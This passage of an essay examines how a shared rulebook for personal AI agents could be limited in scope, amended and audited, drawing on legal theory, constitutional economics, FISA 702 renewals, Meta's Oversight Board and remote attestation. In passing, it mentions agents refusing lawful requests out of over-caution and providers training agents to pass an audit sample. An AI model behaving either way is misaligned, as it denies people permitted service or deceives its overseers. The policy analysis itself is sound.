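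A check at the DNA supplier would apply to every customer, including one whose agent runs at home outside any rulebook. The authority would learn nothing from it about that customer's flights, rent or politics. The check couldn't catch someone who already had the materials, and new methods might make the supplier unnecessary. Where it works, though, the world can have a single rule against pathogens without giving a central body access to everybody's agent.

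## Limits on what the rules may say

A ban on fraud applies to nearly everything an agent buys, sells or promises, whereas a check at a DNA supplier doesn't affect most of people's dealings. How far a rule authority could stretch the ban depends partly on its wording. Lawyers, political theorists and computer scientists have developed four limits that could help. The rulebook could contain only prohibitions, the prohibitions could be general and public, the authority could have only the powers on a fixed list, and controls on access to money, data and machines could replace many rules about behaviour.

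An invented draft shows what each limit would remove:

1. Every agent shall act to reduce fraud and other conduct that damages trust in trade.
2. The authority may send agents confidential lists of people and practices to avoid.
3. The authority may take any other measure it considers necessary to protect buyers.
4. Every agent shall give the authority access to its principal's accounts and messages.

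Each clause has a legitimate purpose. Scammers would study a published list, new scams appear faster than legislatures can act, and nobody can trace stolen money without records.

### Bans instead of goals

Clause 1 gives every agent a goal, so it isn't a side constraint in Nozick's sense, which only limits how an agent may act. A goal of reducing fraud has no stopping point, because there is always another seller to investigate. Allowing only prohibitions therefore prevents an authority from expanding its scope by repeatedly finding new ways to pursue an existing goal.

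The economist Friedrich Hayek observed in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that nearly all the rules that let strangers live together are prohibitions. He thought English common law imposed only one duty to help someone encountered by chance, which applied to danger on the high seas. He argued that this was because people in a large society don't share the same aims, so common rules can't tell them what to pursue. He added that rules independent of anyone's aims can only narrow the range of permitted actions and can never fully determine which one a person takes.

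Hayek's claim depends on the purpose behind a ban, which may not be clear from its wording. The family on the street had only one option worth choosing after a series of bans, but this isn't a counterexample, because the authority picked those bans using its own score, v, so they weren't independent of its aims.

Anyone can also reword a goal as a prohibition by adding a negative. "Report every suspicious seller" becomes "do not leave a suspicious seller unreported", and both versions rule out every course of action that doesn't include a report. If an agent can't obey a rule by doing nothing, the rule is a duty, even if it is worded as a prohibition.

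A more careful drafter would write "do not pay anyone whose honesty you have not verified". An agent can obey that by paying nobody, so the rule passes the test, yet any agent that wants to buy something has to check the seller's honesty first. A stricter test that allowed bans only on harm the agent itself does would exclude this rule, but it would also exclude "do not make DNA for anyone whose order you have not screened", which has the same form and might prevent a pandemic. A reasonable compromise is to allow such conditional bans only for harms that nobody can repair.

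A duty to prevent something is another kind of disguised goal. The duties in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* include preventing invasions and rival superintelligences. The watchman could obey a ban on invading simply by not invading anyone, but to prevent invasions it must watch every army and be able to defeat any of them.

With this limit in place, clause 1 can forbid an agent to commit fraud but can't tell it to fight fraud.

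### General and public rules

Clause 2 lets the authority act against people by name and in secret. A small hotel could disappear from every agent's search results without its owner learning why. Hayek wanted rules to apply to an unknown number of future cases, so that their makers couldn't foresee whom they would help or hurt. This limit stops the authority from growing by adding targets one at a time. It also makes capture less profitable, because a hotel chain can't obtain a rule against a particular competitor.

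In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller used the story of an inept king called Rex to describe what else a rule needs. Rex fails to make law in eight ways, which *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. He decides each case as it comes, keeps his rules secret, backdates them, and writes them so nobody can understand them. He also contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules too often for people to plan around them, and enforces something other than what he announced.

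Software makes several of these failures easier. An authority could change a rule every night by remote update, and the programmers in the speed-limit experiment enforced different versions of one published limit. Agents also make it harder to say what counts as a clear rule, because a 4,000-page definition of fraud might be perfectly clear to every agent but useless to their principals. Fuller required that the affected party be able to learn the rule, and here that includes the principal and anyone the agent deals with.

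*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraints written in a form that machines can check, and bodies to hear disputes about them. It quotes Fuller's warning that no single concentration of intelligence and good will can make government by rules succeed. Fuller argued that the people who draft rules and the people who interpret them depend on each other, so even a brilliant drafter can't make the rules succeed alone.

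A rule worded in general terms can still single out one person or country. Hayek's example is a rule for everybody whose fingerprints fit a certain formula, which applies to a single individual. In the early 1900s Germany favoured Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland, by lowering its duty on brown or dappled cattle that were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month each summer grazing above 800 metres.

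A rule authority could do this far more precisely. Hayek defended general rules as a way to cope with ignorance, since lawmakers can't know the circumstances of everyone a rule will affect. An authority that could test a draft against the records of a hundred million agents would know who would lose before it settled on the wording. It could then search for wording that looks general but applies to only one street.

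Generality also doesn't limit how much a rule forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) classifies generality, clarity, publicity and stability as formal principles, and some theorists apply them without regard to a law's purpose. A ban on all private air prices would satisfy all four principles and still push families on every street towards the official fee.

The publicity requirement rules out the secret lists in clause 2, and the generality requirement rules out naming people at all. The clarity requirement removes "other conduct that damages trust in trade" from clause 1, since nobody could tell in advance what that covers. A real drawback is that swindlers would learn more about the rule than under the original draft. Courts can still deal with a named swindler by hearing the evidence against that person.

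### A farmer's wheat and a closed list of powers

Clause 3 lets the authority do anything it considers necessary. A closed list of powers would let it do only what the list mentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difference between citizens, who may do whatever the law doesn't expressly prohibit, and officials, who arguably should act only with express authorisation. A closed list should stop an authority from using its systems for new purposes, as the courts did with Cleanfeed, or from giving itself powers in an emergency.

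The United States has tested this limit for more than two centuries. Its constitution lists the powers of Congress, which James Madison called "few and defined". One of them is to regulate commerce among the states. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995) recounts how that power grew. In 1935 the Court struck down federal rules on pay and hours at a business operating within one state, because the business affected trade between states only indirectly. The Court warned that without a distinction between direct and indirect effects, there would be "virtually no limit to the federal power". Two years later it dropped that distinction when it upheld a national labour law, and from then on it asked how close and substantial the effect on trade was.

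The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) stretched the power furthest. Roscoe Filburn grew a little winter wheat on his small dairy and poultry farm in Ohio. He sold some, fed some to his animals, and kept the rest for flour and seed. A 1938 federal law tried to raise wheat prices by limiting how much farmers grew. Filburn harvested 23 acres, about 12 more than his allotment, and the government penalized him.

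The Court upheld it unanimously. A farmer who eats his own wheat doesn't buy any, so home-grown wheat competes with wheat on the market. Filburn's share was trivial, but the Court added it to the share of every farmer in the same position, and the total was large enough to affect the price.

A rule authority whose only power is to regulate conduct that substantially affects trade between agents can still regulate almost any common activity if it may add up the effects of everyone who does it. The family's air price costs delivery companies perhaps £300 a year, which hardly matters. If families on 100,000 streets do the same, the total cost is £30 million, and the authority can regulate every one of them.

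Sikkenga notes in an introduction to *Wickard v. Filburn* that the Court struck down no other major federal law under the commerce clause for more than fifty years. By then, according to Law & Liberty's *Why Lopez Fizzled*, commentators on all sides assumed that Congress could in effect regulate whatever it wanted.

In March 1992 a pupil in his last year at a San Antonio high school brought a concealed handgun and five bullets to school. Texas charged him under state law, but dropped the case the next day when federal agents charged him under a 1990 act that banned guns near schools. The federal government argued that guns in schools affect commerce both by leading to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and by disrupting lessons, which makes pupils less productive when they become workers.

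The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if effects on costs and productivity were enough to justify a federal law, Congress could also regulate marriage, divorce and what schools teach. The government's lawyers couldn't name anything Congress couldn't regulate under their argument. The majority refused to "pile inference upon inference" until a listed power became a general power. It also objected that the act didn't require prosecutors to show any link between the gun in each case and trade across state lines.

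In 1996 Congress passed the ban again, but only for guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. That condition covers most guns in America, and appeals courts have upheld the new version. In 2005 the Supreme Court relied on the wheat case to let Congress ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own medical use.

Congress's power under the clause grew without any change to the wording, so a closed list can't prevent growth by its wording alone. But not all of the growth was abuse. The Court in *Lopez* acknowledged that once-local businesses had become national. Congress also used the wider power in 1964 to forbid hotels and restaurants to turn away Black customers, which many states would not have done. A list that kept its old meaning would have prevented that law as well as the abuses.

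The American experience suggests that a rulebook should list the acts an authority may perform instead of the subjects it may regulate. "Commerce" is a subject, and nearly everything has some connection with it. A power to publish rulings on whether a described act is fraud is harder to enlarge by adding up small effects. The list should also leave out words such as "affecting", "related to" and "necessary", because they would extend it to anything someone can connect to a listed item. The drawback is that the authority couldn't freeze every agent's payments during a cyberattack, so banks or a legislature would have to do that.

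### Keys instead of rules

Clause 4 opens everyone's accounts to the authority so that it can look for misconduct. Object-capability security is a way of designing software that is meant to prevent much of that misconduct by limiting what each program can reach. On most computers a program can use almost anything its user can, so a card game could read the user's letters. With object capabilities, a program starts with no access and needs a capability for each resource it uses. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies the resource and permits a particular use of it. *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* (2022) illustrates the idea with a car key. Nobody can drive a car by default, and the key lets its holder drive that one car.

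The computer scientist Mark Miller did much to develop the approach. In *Robust Composition* (2006), he looked for ways to let separately written programs cooperate without damaging one another. Agents with different principals have much the same problem.

Suppose the family with the asthmatic child wants an air filter. A parent gives the agent a capability to spend up to £120 from one account before Friday. The agent finds a filter for £95 and gives the shop a narrower capability, to collect £95 once. It gives the courier a code that opens the building's front door on Thursday afternoon. If the shop tries to charge twice, the second payment fails. The courier can't enter the flat, and neither the courier nor the shop can see the child's medical records, because nobody gave them those capabilities. The parent can cancel any of the permissions at any time.

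The owner of each resource enforced their own consent, so these results required no rule against overcharging, snooping or burglary, and no central body to decide what such a rule meant. This limit therefore blocks the growth that comes from reusing a central filter, because there isn't one. Van Cutsem's *Designing Least Authority JavaScript Apps* teaches the same principle to programmers of ordinary web software, so applying it doesn't depend on speculative technology.

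The approach replaces rules against taking and trespassing much better than rules against lying. If the shop lies about having a filter to sell, the parent's permission is still valid and the £95 still leaves the account as instructed. A threat can also produce a valid permission. Nor does the approach stop diesel fumes, which reach the child without passing through anything the family can lock, or price fixing, in which sellers use only their own goods.

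People may also grant too much authority. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, in *The Structure of Authority*, point out that programmers commonly do this because it makes software work more smoothly. They argue that no one can tell how much authority a request needs until someone makes it. A personal agent receives a stream of unforeseen requests, so its principal will be tempted to approve everything in advance. A large shop could also refuse to sell to anyone who didn't give it access to their messages. Customers would still consent individually, but they would hardly be free to refuse.

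Some harms would still give the authority a reason to inspect private records. One reader of the night-watchman proposal suggested an AI inspector that looked for a single kind of weapon and then had its memory wiped, leaving only an official report. Another replied that people would have no reason to trust the promise, and that once they had accepted such searches, others would want to use them for something else. A capability can narrow the inspection by giving the authority a key to the records of one disputed payment rather than a standing key to everyone's accounts.

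### Who owned what in the first place

Keys presuppose owners, and people disagree about who owns what. This disagreement affects even the simplest prohibitions. Another reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked whether trespassing on private land counts as violence, and whether squatting does. The equivalent among countries would be Chinese police arriving in Taiwan to arrest people, or a region trying to secede from a state that was massacring its inhabitants. The reader concluded that no simple, unambiguous rules could cover international politics.

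An argument on the website of the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, develops the trespass example. A person who wanders onto someone's land touches and threatens nobody. If the owner throws the walker out, the owner is the first to use force, unless everyone already agrees that the land belongs to the owner. "Don't start violence" therefore can't be applied until someone has settled who owns what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether ownership comes from labour or from getting there first, and about how much anyone may take.

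Whoever writes a rule against fraud, however short, also has to adopt some view of what people owe one another. A seller who conceals that the upstairs neighbour plays the drums has defrauded the buyer only if the buyer had a right to know. Hayek accepted that the law can't forbid everything that hurts someone, since a customer who stops buying from a shop may ruin it. He thought the law should protect only "legitimate" expectations, but he also said that the rules define which expectations those are.

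The best reply is that a small core of rules, even a disputed one, is still better than an open mandate. People who disagree about squatters and drummers agree that selling an air filter that doesn't exist is fraud, so disagreement about harder cases doesn't make every interpretation equally good. Hayek argued that a test can eliminate unjust rules without identifying a single just system, and that several systems, though not all, might pass it. In *Principles or Expediency?* (1971), he wanted general principles to bind every authority, including a democratic majority.

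An open mandate also deprives people of grounds for complaint. If an authority may act only against fraud, a family that loses its air price can object that nobody lied. If it may do whatever protects buyers, the family must instead prove that the price did buyers no harm, to officials who have already decided that it did. The majority in *Lopez* could rule against Congress because the Constitution lists Congress's powers, even though no major law had been found to exceed that list in half a century.

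This reply works less well when the disputed question is the one people care about most. People in Taiwan would not accept having its status called an edge case. Similarly, a ban on fraud can't settle whether families on a street have a right to clean air or trucks have a right to drive through. If a shared rulebook used its fraud ban to decide that, it would no longer be narrow.

### The fraud rule that survives

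After all four limits, the draft might look like this:

1. No agent may state as fact something that it or its principal knows to be false in order to obtain money, property, services or rights from someone else.
2. Clause 1 binds every agent in the same words. A ruling on its meaning applies only to acts that take place after the authority has published the ruling, with reasons an ordinary principal can follow.
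3. The authority may rule on whether a described kind of act breaks clause 1, and may require providers to block acts that do. It has no other powers.
4. An agent may use only the accounts, data and devices that their owners have opened to it. The authority may see the records of a transaction only if someone has complained about it and a party to it or a court releases them.

A family that invents an asthmatic child to collect fees breaks clause 1, and so does a shop that sells nonexistent filters. Parents whose child has asthma can post a price without a doctor's letter, because they know their statement is true. To stop them, the authority would have to publish a ruling that parents without a letter know their child is healthy. A compliant court might allow that, but everyone could see how far the ruling had moved from the clause's wording.

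The new rule allows some bad behaviour. A landlord's agent can photograph a flat only from the angle that makes it look good, and a seller can deliberately avoid finding out whether a claim is true. Extending clause 1 to careless statements would cover that seller, but it would also let the authority treat a missing doctor's letter as carelessness. Local consumer law could cover these cases instead, since it imposes penalties after the fact and lets a judge hear excuses.

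An over-cautious provider might also block any claim its agent can't confirm, and the family would then lose its air price without any ruling. Clause 3 doesn't let the authority correct that, because the list covers only acts that break clause 1. A power to order providers to permit lawful acts would help the family, but it would also give the authority a say over everything agents may do.

Clause 3 has a more basic weakness that better drafting can't fix. Anyone able to amend the clause could restore the words "any other measure it considers necessary" and recover the whole original mandate.

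## Limits on how the rules are changed and checked

Requiring more people to approve an amendment makes it harder for anyone to restore a mandate like that. But a voting threshold high enough to stop every bad amendment would stop the good ones too. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to balance the risk of passing bad amendments against the risk of blocking good ones.

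### How many people should have to agree

The model in Econlib's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* takes the point of view of one group member who can't predict which side of future votes they will be on. The group may outvote this person and do things that harm them. The expected harm falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort as the required number grows. The increase is steep near unanimity, because each member can then demand large concessions for a vote that nobody else can supply. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

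Let s be the share of voters who must agree. For illustration, let the cost of being outvoted be 100(1 − s)² and the cost of reaching agreement 50s². The total is

C = 100(1 − s)² + 50s²

The total cost is lowest where −200(1 − s) + 100s = 0, which gives s = 2/3. It is about 33 at that threshold, compared with 37.5 under a simple majority and 50 under unanimity. If people came to depend on agents for their homes and incomes, a bad rule might do four times as much harm. The cost of being outvoted would then be 400(1 − s)², and the best threshold would rise to 8/9. The total cost would be about 44 at that threshold and 112.5 under a simple majority. Under unanimity it would still be 50, which is nearly as good as the best threshold.

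A majority of 51 per cent has no special status in the model. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want the strictest thresholds for decisions that alter their rights. One of their examples is zoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may require nearly all nearby owners to agree.

Personal agents could reduce the time and effort needed to reach agreement. If both were negligible, a rational person would always want unanimity, according to Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*. If agents bargain as quickly as Krier expects and cut both to a tenth, the best threshold in the first example would rise from 67 to 95 per cent. But faster bargaining doesn't remove the incentive to hold out for a high price, and an agent can do so as easily as a person can.

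Buchanan and Tullock note that people have less to fear from being outvoted when laws must apply generally, so they can accept a lower voting threshold. A rulebook limited to general prohibitions could therefore be somewhat easier to amend than one that lets the authority single people out.

The model fails when people know in advance which side they will be on, and a large provider knows it will be a provider for years. If nine providers voted on the rulebook, eight might approve a certification fee that no newcomer could afford. An eight-ninths threshold would not prevent this unless principals and non-principals could also vote.

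### Making rules easier to remove than to add

A high threshold makes every existing rule harder to change, including the bad ones. In a simple example, voters' ideal levels of strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each voter prefers whichever of two rules is closer to their ideal. A simple majority could raise a rule from 2 to as far as 8. A two-thirds threshold would let it rise only to about 4.7, and a four-fifths threshold would prevent any increase. If the rule instead stood at 9, nine in ten voters would want it looser, but an eight-ninths threshold would let them lower it only to about 8.8.

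Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment. Gilbert (2017) argues in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment not only makes change difficult but also makes the changes that do pass small. It can also bring change to a halt. In a simulated parliament in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026), a two-thirds threshold reduced approvals to almost none once there were enough independent members. Someone who wants few new rules might welcome that, but it would also keep the old rules in force.

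One remedy is to require eight ninths of the votes to add or widen a rule but only a simple majority to repeal one. Voters could then lower the rule at 9 to 5, the middle voter's ideal, in a single vote. A stronger version would let one third of voters repeal a rule that had needed two thirds to pass. The rule would then last only while more than two thirds supported it, whereas if repeal also took two thirds, it would survive until its support fell to one third.

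One objection to unequal thresholds is that they favour one outcome over another. The legal scholar Michael Rappaport accepts this about supermajority rules in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, and agrees that anyone who proposes one has to justify it. For a shared rulebook, the justification would be that rule-makers add rules after disasters more readily than they remove them in calm periods. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) are more concerned in *Symmetric Entrenchment* about a legislature that passes a law by a bare majority and then protects it against repeal. They argue that a law that is hard to repeal should generally have been hard to pass.

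A ban on making pathogens should be hard to change in both directions, since a brief lapse could be catastrophic. Easy repeal is dangerous even for a ban on fraud, because a narrow majority angry about one bad ruling could abolish the whole ban, and restoring it would take an eight-ninths majority. A year's delay before a repeal took effect would give people time to reconsider. Providers would also need only a bare majority to exempt "recommendations made in the ordinary course of the provider's business", because an exemption narrows the ban. A bare majority should therefore be enough only for changes that benefit everyone the rule binds.

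In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes choosing how hard each kind of rule should be to amend. In a building where agents represent tenants, owners and operators, prices and temperature ranges would be fairly easy to change. Changing the rules about who may adjust them, and how, would require a more demanding procedure. Ghoroghi presents the choice of which rules belong at which level as an open research question.

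### Rules that end unless someone renews them

A sunset clause removes a rule without a campaign for repeal. If each term lasts T years and legislators renew a share r of expiring rules, a rule lasts on average

L = T / (1 − r)

A sunset clause is useful only if legislators sometimes let rules expire. If rules have five-year terms and legislators renew 60 per cent of them each time, a rule lasts an average of 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 years. An authority that added 3 rules a year would end up with about 38, instead of the 150 it would have if rules lasted fifty years. If legislators renewed 90 per cent, the average life would be fifty years and the total would be 150 again.

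One example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. It let US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual".

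In April 2026, the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal of the surveillance law, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reports. Congress extended the law for ten days and then for another 45, but it expired for the first time on 12 June.

The surveillance continued anyway, because existing orders remain valid until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), a court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. A sunset clause in the rules for agents would need to cancel the blocks and orders made under a rule as well as the rule itself. Otherwise, the authority could issue a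 long order shortly before the deadline.

By mid-November, some members of Congress wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members who opposed the surveillance would then have to vote against the whole bill. This kind of take-it-or-leave-it choice gives Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter its power. A separate vote on each expiring rule would prevent this.

Expiry dates also gave Congress regular opportunities to demand changes. The 2024 renewal of Section 702, for instance, wrote into law the approvals that FBI staff already needed before searching for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was slightly higher than the 2024 one. The number had started falling before the 2024 law, so the renewal doesn't explain the whole drop.

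Three renewals and one lapse are too few to estimate a renewal rate. Congress had also let the Patriot Act's power to collect business records expire in March 2020, after renewing it repeatedly. Both laws lasted well over a decade, which suggests that security powers usually last long past their original expiry dates, but not forever.

People are more willing to let something expire if they can manage without it. Stanger imagines a county historical society whose AI system has a three-year charter and shuts down unless the board votes to renew it. The archive is permanent, so the board can refuse without losing any records. Voters can likewise reject a bad renewal of a ban on fraud without legalising fraud, but only if ordinary consumer law still applies to agents after the ban lapses.

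### A budget for rules

A cap on the number of rules works even if legislators want to renew everything. The Canadian province of British Columbia tried one in 2001, when a new government promised to cut regulation by a third within three years. Officials counted about 330,000 regulatory requirements, meaning steps a person or business had to take to comply with a law, regulation or policy. At first, ministries had to remove two requirements for each one they added.

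By 2004 the count had fallen by 37 per cent, to roughly 208,000. The province then required that one rule be removed for each one added, which capped the total. In *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (2015), Laura Jones, who worked for a small-business lobby, reported that the count was still more than 40 per cent below its starting point. The rules removed included limits on the size of televisions in restaurants.

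The province's experience is good evidence that a government can hold down the number of its rules for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence that people became freer, because the count gave a rule about televisions the same weight as one that could close a business. Officials could also meet the target by removing rules that nobody enforced.

A cap on the number of rules would encourage broad wording, since a single ban on "harmful influence" could replace dozens of precise ones. It might be better to cap how much lawful activity the rules prevent. An auditor could keep a sample of 10,000 lawful requests and require agents to refuse no more than 50 of them. If a new rule would raise refusals to 70, its supporters would have to narrow another rule first. The test would also catch agents that enforce the rules too cautiously. But whoever chose the sample would gain influence, and the auditor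 would have to replace the requests regularly so that providers couldn't train their agents to pass.

A budget also needs protection from the body it limits. In 2017, President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to remove two regulations for each new one. President Joe Biden cancelled the order on his first day in office in 2021. A rule authority that adopted its own budget could drop it just as easily.

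### Writing, interpreting, enforcing and auditing

When the rule authority in the street example decided that an unproven air price was fraud, the same body interpreted the rule, widened it and enforced the new version. The traditional remedy is to give these jobs to different bodies. A legislature would write the fraud ban, and an independent tribunal would decide what it covered. Providers would block only what the tribunal had ruled fraudulent, and an auditor would check what the agents had blocked. A haulage company that wanted to stop air prices would have to persuade the tribunal in a hearing where families could reply, and the legislature could still reverse the ruling.

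High thresholds for amendments make independent interpretation more important. If an amendment needs eight ninths of the votes, anyone who can't get them has reason to seek a broader interpretation of the existing rules instead. Congress's power over commerce grew this way, without a change to the Constitution's wording. The rulebook could therefore treat a ruling that widens a ban as an amendment and require the same vote. An auditor could identify such rulings by testing agents on the same past transactions before and after each ruling. If the agents now refused transactions they had previously completed, the ban would have widened.

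The auditor has to be independent because enforcers don't always follow the limits on their own power. From 2018 to 2024, US law required the FBI to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications in a small class of criminal investigations. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance, notes that the FBI conducted dozens of these searches and never got a warrant.

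Ghoroghi would put a separate verifier between the agents in a building and its equipment. The verifier would be a digital twin, a computer model that sensors keep up to date. If the agents agreed to turn down the heating, the twin might predict that one flat would become colder than the rules allow and stop the command. Ghoroghi warns that faulty sensors and modelling errors can make the verifier wrong. It must therefore report its uncertainty, give reasons, allow appeals and be audited. A verifier for fraud would be harder to audit, because auditors would have no instrument like a thermometer to show that a statement is misleading.

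Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible. When the game developers lost their sales on Steam, the card network, the payment processors and Steam could each blame another. To avoid this, an agent that refuses a transaction should tell its principal which rule and ruling it applied, who issued the ruling, and where to appeal. The bodies that share the work must also be independent in practice, which is unlikely if one minister appoints both the tribunal and the auditor.

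### An overseer that Meta created

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, shows how much an overseer can achieve when the company it oversees created it. Users and Meta can refer disputes about posts to the board, which chooses a small number to decide. Meta has agreed to follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

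The board has used these powers against Meta. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company couldn't make it indefinite, because Facebook's own rules contained no such penalty. Facebook then set a limit of two years. The board also criticised Meta's programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment, and it has overturned many of the company's decisions. Its defenders add that Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. Without the board, Meta's users would have had no outside body of this kind to appeal to.

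Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accepts that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary and its reasoning more disciplined. But they can justify only how a company uses its power over speech, not why it should have that power.

That limit became clear in January 2025, when Meta changed its rules on immigration and gender without consulting the board. In April the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure. The board could criticise the new rules and overturn decisions on particular posts, but it couldn't restore the old rules. Stanger blames the board's design, because Meta set up the board and could therefore limit its remit and lifetime. The board's independent funding didn't solve this problem, because Meta had never given the board authority over changes to the rules.

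The powers of a shared rulebook's overseer would have to come from a law that the rule authority can't amend. The overseer should also be able to suspend a new rule before it reaches every agent, because criticism three months later would come too late for people whose agents had already lost them a home or a job.

### What a family could check for itself

The family with the asthmatic child would still have to trust the auditor unless it could check its own agent. Some techniques for proving which rules a machine is running are already in wide use.

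One limit is a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites and issued themselves a false certificate for Google. Companies like it now record their certificates in public logs. The state of such a log is computed from every earlier entry, so anyone with an old copy can detect a deletion. A log for the rulebook would record every rule, ruling and emergency order, with its date and author. People would need to compare copies, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different users.

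A cryptographic fingerprint lets people check that two copies of the rulebook are identical. A program turns the text into a short code, often 64 characters long. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same code. The family could compare the fingerprint of its agent's rulebook with the one in the log. But if a rule required agents to avoid "everyone on the current list", the authority could change the list without changing the rule's fingerprint. A retrained model might also apply the same rule more broadly. The log would also need fingerprints of the lists and the model.

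Even a matching file doesn't show that the agent is using it. With remote attestation, a chip measures the software on its machine and signs the result with a secret key. The family's phone can check the signature and compare the measurement with the log before sending any data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI tasks for iPhones on Apple's servers, already works roughly this way. Stanger cites it as evidence that operators can prove what their machines are running without being able to read what users do on them.

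Attestation depends on the chip keeping its key secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract these keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. A provider has physical access to its own servers, so people would also need some assurance about who can open the machines.

| Check | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
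|---|---|---|
| Public log | Nobody has altered or deleted a recorded change | The authority recorded every change |
| Fingerprint | Two copies of a rulebook, list or model are identical | An agent is using that copy |
| Attestation | A machine is running the published software, if its chip is secure | The software interprets the rules correctly |

None of these checks can prove that a rule or its interpretation is fair. If the authority published a ruling that unproven air prices were fraud, the log would be complete, the fingerprints would match and every agent would pass attestation. The family would still lose its price, though it would know why. For the same reason, attestation could meet only part of Forethought's condition that an enforcer have a guaranteed narrow remit.

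Attestation can also increase the authority's power, because shops could check a family's agent with the same technique the family uses to check its provider. If every shop refused agents that couldn't prove they were running the official rulebook, a person with a modified agent at home couldn't use it to trade with any of them. The law could limit this by giving users a right to demand attestation from providers without giving shops a right to demand it from users. Shops would then find it harder to keep out agents built for fraud.

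Orderly procedures may even make people more willing to accept bad rules. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China regarded controversial policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they took a legal form. This effect appeared even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A rulebook for AI agents could likewise gain undeserved trust because it has a perfect public log.

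### Rules with public authors

Abiri proposes that the public write the rules. Legislatures, regulators or other bodies that people already recognise would adopt them openly and publish their reasons. Amendments would follow a fixed schedule, and anyone could petition for a change and receive a reply. Someone harmed by a decision could get an impartial review within a published time limit. Abiri doubts that people everywhere would accept a single global set of rules, and suggests that countries or cities add their own to a common base.

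Taiwan used a similar method in 2024, when faked videos promoting investment scams spread there. The government recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss what platforms should do. According to Stanger, many first wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, new anti-fraud legislation made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. The government made the final decision, so the citizens' influence depended on its willingness to listen.

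*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent version of this process for national AI models, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would suggest changes to a model's constitution, a committee would deliberate on them, and unannounced edits would not be allowed. If groups still disagreed, the document would include the minority's wording beside the majority's and record who had supported each. This would help expose capture, because an auditor could see if the same group lost every time.

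Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. The result is encouraging for open participation, but it makes the choice of committee crucial. An organised group would gain more influence from a few committee seats than from thousands of citizens' suggestions, and real lobbyists may be more inventive than simulated ones.

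Somebody also has to choose the first committee and decide how it will vote. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can authorise these choices through a process that doesn't exist yet. Buchanan and Tullock faced the same problem when they asked who chooses the voting threshold, and set it aside by assuming that everyone agrees at the founding. Billions of people will never all agree on a rulebook for their agents, so the first version would bind many who had voted against it or had no vote.
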